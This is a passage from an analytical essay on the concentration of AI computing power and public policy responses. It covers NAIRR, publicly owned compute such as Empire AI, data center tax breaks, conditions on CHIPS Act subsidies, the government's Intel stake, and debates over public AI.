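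The critics also argue more generally that wider access does not reduce the largest firms' dominance. A researcher with free credits still uses those firms' chips, clouds and models, and the firms still decide what to build next and what to charge. In the critics' view, NAIRR offers "on-ramps" into a captured market. This describes the market accurately, but the task force never promised to change who owned the infrastructure. Its four goals were to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. NAIRR could meet all four without changing Nvidia's market share, so the critics' objection is really to calling such a program democratization.

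### Publicly owned computers

Governments could own the computers if access is not enough. John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who helped draft the original NAIRR proposal, opposed this idea. He told *Science* in 2021 that commercial cloud providers were doing the innovation, and that a government supercomputer center "would be obsolete within a few years".

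The data supports him on how fast computers fall behind. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a machine that matched the world's best when it began operating would have about 6 percent of the leader's performance three years later.

Amazon's and Microsoft's chips age as quickly as publicly owned ones, and their customers pay for the replacements. The NAIRR task force planned to bring in new providers every two years to keep the system up to date, and a public owner could buy new machines on the same schedule if legislators kept funding the purchases. Many researchers also don't need the largest machine. A laboratory that tests models for bias or studies proteins can do a lot with a computer a few years behind the frontier.

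New York chose public control by giving the universities in Empire AI their own computing center upstate instead of a contract with a cloud company. The state committed $275 million, and the Simons Foundation and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, added $125 million. California legislators proposed a similar resource, CalCompute, within the University of California. SB 1047 would have started the planning, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 later set up a consortium to design the system.

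Both projects could free researchers from renting commercial clouds, and neither has to let a donor choose who uses the machines. They do much less about the other two layers. A public computing center still has to buy advanced chips, most likely designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC. Empire AI's initial $400 million is less than 6 percent of the estimated hardware cost of xAI's machine, so the project can make New York's universities more independent but can't compete with the largest companies.

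### Whether the market is opening

Since 2023 competition has grown among companies that build AI models, but there is less sign of it among those that supply the compute.

Vipra and Myers West wrote in 2023 that anyone who wanted to compete in large-scale AI would have to build models larger than the best existing ones. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent in a day. Chinese companies have since kept their open models within months of the best American models, and a business that runs an open Chinese model doesn't have to pay OpenAI or Google for access.

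Better methods have also contributed more than size to recent AI progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

Vipra and Myers West had already noted part of this, citing an OpenAI estimate that training a model to the standard of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2020, while hardware improving at its usual pace would have given only an 11-fold reduction. But better methods don't remove the need for compute, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to those methods. Kaplan still considered compute vital to AI research.

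The AI Now Institute gave two replies to the DeepSeek objection. Newer reasoning models use a lot of computation each time they answer a question, so a cheap training run doesn't make a model cheap to use. And if efficiency makes AI cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total demand for computing rises. Shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day Nvidia's fell, which suggests investors expected companies with customers and products to gain from cheaper models.

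These are good reasons to expect cloud companies to keep making money, but they are weaker evidence of a closed market. AI Now argues that the largest companies win whether compute stays scarce or becomes cheap, so its argument can't show which way the market is moving.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write in *Artificial Power* that the main players had barely changed since 2023, and list Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Half of these companies are newcomers, which would be unusual if the industry were closed to new firms. They answer that Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

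OpenAI's early history supports these critics. The researcher Jack Corrigan, interviewed for The Capitol Forum's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, found it alarming that OpenAI tied itself so closely to an incumbent within months of releasing ChatGPT, because he thought it was the startup most likely to succeed alone. By 2025 OpenAI no longer had to use Microsoft exclusively, but according to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft was still entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

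Anthropic depends on its suppliers too. It has become a serious competitor to Google and Microsoft in AI models by promising large sums to the companies that supply compute. It has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

### What subsidies add to concentration

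Most causes of concentration in compute have little to do with recent AI subsidies. The US government did not create ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines or get programmers to learn Nvidia's CUDA software. Nvidia, TSMC and Amazon would almost certainly hold the same positions if Congress had never proposed NAIRR. Subsidies can still reinforce a lead, and Vipra and Myers West warn that dominant chipmakers can easily capture factory subsidies such as those in the CHIPS Act.

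The AI Now Institute has a stronger example in state tax breaks. In 2019 Indiana exempted data centers from sales tax on equipment and energy for up to 50 years. A 1,000-megawatt center there would pay an estimated $492.6 million a year for electricity, so at Indiana's 7 percent rate the state would give up about $34 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over 50 years. The exemption on one site's electricity is worth about as much each year as the most any provider could have received from NAIRR. The exemption is also worth more at larger sites, so the companies that build the most capacity benefit most.

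It is less clear that these tax breaks change who dominates the market. AI Now notes that states compete for data centers and that large technology companies can afford their own infrastructure. If so, a tax break mostly affects where Amazon builds. The deal may have been bad for Indiana's taxpayers, but Amazon would probably have been just as dominant if it had built in Ohio.

AI Now's better argument is that technology companies can make larger bets when someone else will cover part of the loss. Utilities plan to spend billions of dollars on power for data centers, but their contracts with very large customers guarantee payment for only about two years on average. If demand for AI falls, other customers could be left paying for the unused equipment. Companies that are already large can bet the most, so this could increase concentration, though AI Now does not estimate by how much.

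Competition enforcement can have a more direct effect. In February 2022, Nvidia abandoned its attempt to buy Arm under pressure from the FTC and European regulators. Many of Nvidia's competitors use Arm's chip designs, and the FTC had feared that Nvidia would restrict their access.

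## Public-interest conditions on government support

State tax breaks for data centers mostly fail the test that Kak and Myers West set for industrial policy, though public support for scientific data can pass it. Some of the conditions the critics would attach to aid would be much easier for a government to enforce than others. Under the CHIPS Act, the conditions Congress wrote into the law have lasted better than the ones officials added.

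### Testing the tax breaks

The test requires benefits that serve the national interest and would not occur without government support. Whether a data center tax break passes depends on whose interest counts. An exemption that brings Amazon to Indiana instead of Ohio may give Indiana construction work and local taxes it would not otherwise have had, but the country gains nothing. By a national standard, the exemption passes only if the data center would not otherwise have been built in any state.

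Some evidence suggests that the largest companies don't need government help. In January 2026 Microsoft promised not to ask local governments for lower property taxes on its data centers. The promise doesn't cover state sales tax exemptions, but Microsoft could probably do without those too.

Critics also ask what else the money could buy. The AI Now Institute collection gives school lunches and home healthcare as examples, and contrasts home healthcare with medical AI software. At roughly $4.50 a meal, the $34 million a year that Indiana would give up in taxes on one very large site's electricity would buy lunch for about 42,000 children for a school year. But Indiana would have that money only if the company would have come without the exemption. Otherwise, there would have been no tax to collect.

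Supporters of AI have better evidence of its benefits than critics usually acknowledge. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute (2025) calls these benefits "overstated and underproven" and complains that companies promote studies they ran themselves. But it accepts that AI can help cancer research, for example through better screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29 percent more cancers than those who didn't, with 44 percent less reading work.

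AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a stronger example because it depended on public money. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, largely with public funding. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold passes both parts of the test and disproves the claim that nobody has shown any public benefit from supporting AI. However, the support that mattered was an archive open to everyone, and AlphaFold's success is not evidence that data centers need tax exemptions.

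AI Now argued in 2025 that the tools most useful to science were not chatbots or large language models. That distinction has weakened as general-purpose models have improved. But better models also help companies raise private money, which makes it harder to show that they need subsidies.

### What the critics would require

In *Administering a Democratic Industrial Policy*, Amy Kapczynski and Joel Michaels of Yale Law School argue that government aid needs conditions because grants, loans and contracts often escape two checks that apply to regulations. An agency usually has to invite public comment on a regulation, and a court can review it. They therefore want governments to build two kinds of power. "Administrative power" is officials' technical and legal ability to carry out a policy in the public interest. "Countervailing power" is the organized ability of disadvantaged groups to influence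 both the government and the companies it pays.

Isabel Estevez (2023) treats conditions as parts that a government can add to a program or remove. Her brief for the Roosevelt Institute, *Multi-Solving, Trade-Offs, and Conditionalities in Industrial Policy*, draws mainly on clean energy and lists examples ranging from wage standards to profit-sharing.

The AI Now Institute has applied the idea to AI most directly. In its 2024 report on Europe, it recommends that any public money, land, water or energy for AI come with conditions on accountability, climate and labor. It wants unions and affected communities to help write the conditions. The People's AI Action Plan, which more than 90 organizations launched in July 2025 in opposition to President Trump's AI agenda, is much vaguer. It calls for "shared prosperity" and "a sustainable future", but AI Now's announcement of the plan leaves concrete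 proposals to the member organizations.

Many of the critics' proposals are not conditions on aid. They would bind companies that never took a subsidy.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Who it would bind | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet wage standards and have no record of labor violations | Estevez | Companies that receive aid | The government withholds the money. |
| Separate cloud services from other businesses | AI Now | All the largest technology companies | A new law or a court order |
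| Delete illegally obtained data and the models trained on it | AI Now | Every company | FTC orders |
| Buy renewable energy and invest in efficiency | AI Now | Data centers with tax exemptions | The state withdraws the exemption. |
| Report water and energy use every quarter | AI Now | Every data center | A state agency collects the reports. |
| Limit stock buybacks | Kapczynski and Michaels, Estevez | Companies that receive aid | Terms in the funding contract |
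| Give the government shares | Kapczynski and Michaels | Companies that receive aid | The government's rights as a shareholder |
| Lose federal contracts after repeated violations | AI Now | Companies that sell AI to the government | A ban on bidding |

#### Workers

Kapczynski and Michaels think unions should help enforce the conditions on government support. An agency can require a company to offer apprenticeships, but a union is better placed to notice if the apprentices are just cheap labor. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers who report that a company has broken its funding contract.

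*Artificial Power* describes how a union of state workers in Pennsylvania negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI. The state agreed to this as an employer, but it could ask the same of a company it subsidizes.

#### Competition

The AI Now Institute proposes requiring Amazon, Microsoft and Google to turn their cloud businesses into fully independent companies. It would also bar cloud companies from selling their own foundation models and chip designers from investing in AI developers. It also proposes milder rules that would stop a cloud provider from favoring its own products or using its customers' data to compete with them.

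Separation would be hard to achieve without Congress. In its search monopoly case against Google, the Justice Department sought to restrict the company's investments in AI firms but later softened the demand. AI Now would ban such partnerships between the largest cloud companies and competing AI developers, but this would cut off the kind of money that helped Anthropic grow.

#### Data

The FTC can already make companies delete illegally obtained data and the models they built with it. It developed this remedy during the first Trump administration and has used it against the photo app Everalbum and the children's diet app Kurbo. AI Now also wants to stop companies from collecting data for one purpose and later using it to train AI.

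Neither proposal depends on a subsidy, but a version of the second could go into government contracts. Kak and Myers West warn that companies selling AI to federal agencies may get privileged access to government data. A contract could forbid them to train on it. Deletion would be much harder to impose on a leading AI company than on a diet app, because a court would have to be willing to order the company to destroy a model that millions of people use.

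#### The environment

AI Now would prefer to repeal data center tax exemptions. Failing that, it would require recipients to buy renewable energy or cap the exemptions' value per permanent job. It also wants utility commissions to put data centers in a separate rate class, with long contracts and minimum payments, so that households don't pay for power plants the data centers don't end up needing. It would reject new nuclear power for data centers along with fossil fuels, which works against its climate goals because nuclear plants emit very little carbon.

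In March 2026 several large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centers need. That is close to what AI Now wants, but the pledge is voluntary, unlike a rate that a utility commission can enforce. Even modest rules can fail; according to AI Now, opponents stopped a Virginia bill on data center transparency by citing national security.

AI Now has also called for a halt to large new data centers until protections are in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March 2026. A moratorium would apply to every developer, whether or not it had asked for public money.

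#### Control and returns

Kapczynski and Michaels describe degrees of public control over companies. A government has the most control when it owns and runs an enterprise, and almost none when it offers a tax credit or buys at the market price. In between, it can demand access to a company's accounts, a seat on the board, free use of inventions that public money paid for, or shares. Drawing on the legal scholar Saule Omarova, they also include a "golden share", which gives the government authority over a company only in agreed circumstances.

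Their most practical example is California's contract with a nonprofit drugmaker for cheap insulin. The drugmaker must give the state information on its production costs and reinvest any profits in the program, and the state can appoint members to the board overseeing the project. A contract for publicly funded AI could include the same terms, though Microsoft would be less willing to accept them than a nonprofit that wants to make cheap insulin.

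### What happened to the CHIPS Act's conditions

The CHIPS Act is the best American test of these ideas, although it subsidizes factories that make chips for many uses besides AI. The Act requires companies to pay construction workers the prevailing local wage. The Commerce Department added a requirement that companies seeking more than $150 million provide affordable childcare for the people who build and run the plants. The department also required large recipients to share part of any unexpectedly high profits.

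Kak and Myers West report that TSMC objected to the labor provisions and complained about American workers' skills and work ethic. They call Morris Chang, the company's founder, its chief executive, but he had retired in 2018. They also describe opposition to "unionization mandates", but the Act requires prevailing wages, not unions. The interview they cite on the shortage of American talent took place four months before the Act passed. It shows what Chang thought of manufacturing in America, but offers little evidence about the conditions.

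Construction workers at TSMC's site in Phoenix alleged safety violations and described accidents. When the company sought fast visas for workers from Taiwan, a local pipe trades union petitioned against the visas and accused it of inventing a skills shortage to hire cheaper labor. TSMC and the Arizona building trades unions reached an agreement on training and safety in December 2023. The company's objections did not change the federal rules, but the conditions evidently did not drive it away, since it accepted an award of $6.6 billion in November 2024.

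Micron's plant near Syracuse, New York, raises doubts about what the public gets in return for subsidies. The state committed $5.5 billion to attract a $100 billion investment, and supporters promised 50,000 good jobs. A local news investigation cited by Kak and Myers West found that this total included temporary and low-paid work. Micron promised about 9,000 jobs. The state's commitment comes to $110,000 per job if all 50,000 are counted, but more than $600,000 if only Micron's 9,000 are. A cap on subsidies per permanent job, like the one AI Now proposes for data centers, would force a state to decide which jobs to count.

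After Trump returned to office, his administration began to loosen the conditions. In February 2025 GlobalWafers, one of the recipients, said that the Commerce Department was reviewing terms that did not fit the president's policies. Officials can't waive the wage rule, because it is in the statute, but the statute doesn't require the childcare plans.

Congress also moved toward aid with fewer conditions. In July 2025 it raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent, and the credit has no wage or childcare requirement. That October, OpenAI asked the White House to extend the credit to AI data centers and servers. If the government agreed, Congress would have to write many of the conditions the critics want into the tax code, because there would be no grant contract to include them in.

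### The stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had promised the company. Progressives had asked for something like this, and Sanders, who had argued since 2022 that taxpayers should get a stake in the chipmakers they subsidize, supported the deal.

The stake gives the public a share of Intel's gains but very little formal control. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, which discourages a sale. In exchange, the deal canceled the profit-sharing and repayment terms on $2.2 billion Intel had already received, and the Commerce Department dropped Intel's construction milestones. Limits on using the money for dividends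 and buybacks remained.

On Kapczynski and Michaels's range, an ownership stake would normally give the government more control than a contract. In Intel's case, the government probably had more control over the company's use of the money before becoming a shareholder.

The administration can bargain for more control when it wants to. In June 2025 it took a golden share in US Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. The share lets the president block plant closures, and within months the administration used that power to keep a plant in Illinois operating. The president holds this real control personally, however, and the workers and local residents whom Kapczynski and Michaels want to empower have no part in it.

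### Whether conditions slow construction

The journalist Ezra Klein argued in 2023 that liberals put so many goals into one project that they fail at the main one, a habit he called "everything-bagel liberalism". His best evidence was a San Francisco building for homeless people. Private funding let the project avoid many of the city's rules, and it took about three years and cost less than $400,000 per apartment. Similar projects took about twice as long and cost much more. Klein feared that too many goals would hurt the CHIPS program too.

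The Phoenix plant doesn't support this fear. TSMC began building it in 2021 and announced in 2023 that production would start a year late, blaming a shortage of skilled workers. It signed its federal award in late 2024, around the time the plant began making chips, so the award's childcare terms can hardly have caused the delay. Childcare might have helped, since the Commerce Department argued that the industry could not find enough workers without hiring more women. But the plant is weak evidence that conditions are harmless, because TSMC did most of the work before they applied. If TSMC was willing to build before it had the award, it may not have needed all of the subsidy.

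Klein's objection applies better to procedures that let opponents stop a project. In 2024 Congress exempted some subsidized chip plants from federal environmental review to avoid delays. Kapczynski and Michaels concede that lawsuits over such reviews have made infrastructure more expensive, and that wealthy homeowners often use public participation to block housing. They would give disadvantaged groups influence while officials are designing a program, without creating new rights to sue. This is a sensible answer, though negotiating with more groups still takes time. Kapczynski and Michaels also can't promise that officials will pick the right groups.

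Estevez writes that there is "no generic answer" to how many goals are too many, and that officials should find out which goals really conflict, try to redesign the program, and admit what they are giving up when they can't. This is good advice for an agency, but it doesn't tell Congress when to stop adding conditions. Prevailing wages and limits on buybacks seem fairly safe because a company can comply while it builds. Requiring local approval before construction is riskier.

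Klein also assumes that the project is worth finishing quickly. Most progressives would agree about clean energy or housing, but many disagree about AI data centers, and those who want a moratorium are deliberately trying to delay them.

### Public AI or less AI

Some progressives want governments to build AI themselves. In 2024 Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made a national security case for public AI, arguing that the government should not depend on a few companies for something so important. They accept much of the case for AI nationalism but conclude that the state should own more of the technology. *From AI Factories to Public Value*, by the European think tank Open Future, calls for a leading open-source European model. Open Future also wants public computing centers to give better terms to public-interest projects.

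Others doubt that the public needs more large-scale AI, whoever owns it. Contributors to AI Now's Europe report argue that such systems may be incompatible with Europe's climate goals, and that much current investment goes to policing and border control. The AI Now Institute adds that infrastructure for training the largest models is hard to repurpose, so a failed public project would leave little of value. Kapczynski and Michaels name cryptocurrency as a sector the state might shrink and home care as one it might expand, but they don't say whether it should shrink or expand AI.

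The People's AI Action Plan avoids the disagreement over whether a public computing cluster is a good use of money. Its signatories include Stop Gen AI and Economic Security California, whose sister organization backed CalCompute. They can oppose Trump's policy together without agreeing on that question.

Advocates of public AI can point out that schools, hospitals and agencies already use AI and will have to keep renting it if there is no public alternative. That is a strong argument for a modest public system built for those users, but a much weaker one for trying to match the largest companies, which would take as much money and electricity as those companies use.

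Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026) counts a €200 billion European investment target announced in February 2025 and a further €100 billion since, and asks whether anyone can verify the claims behind them.
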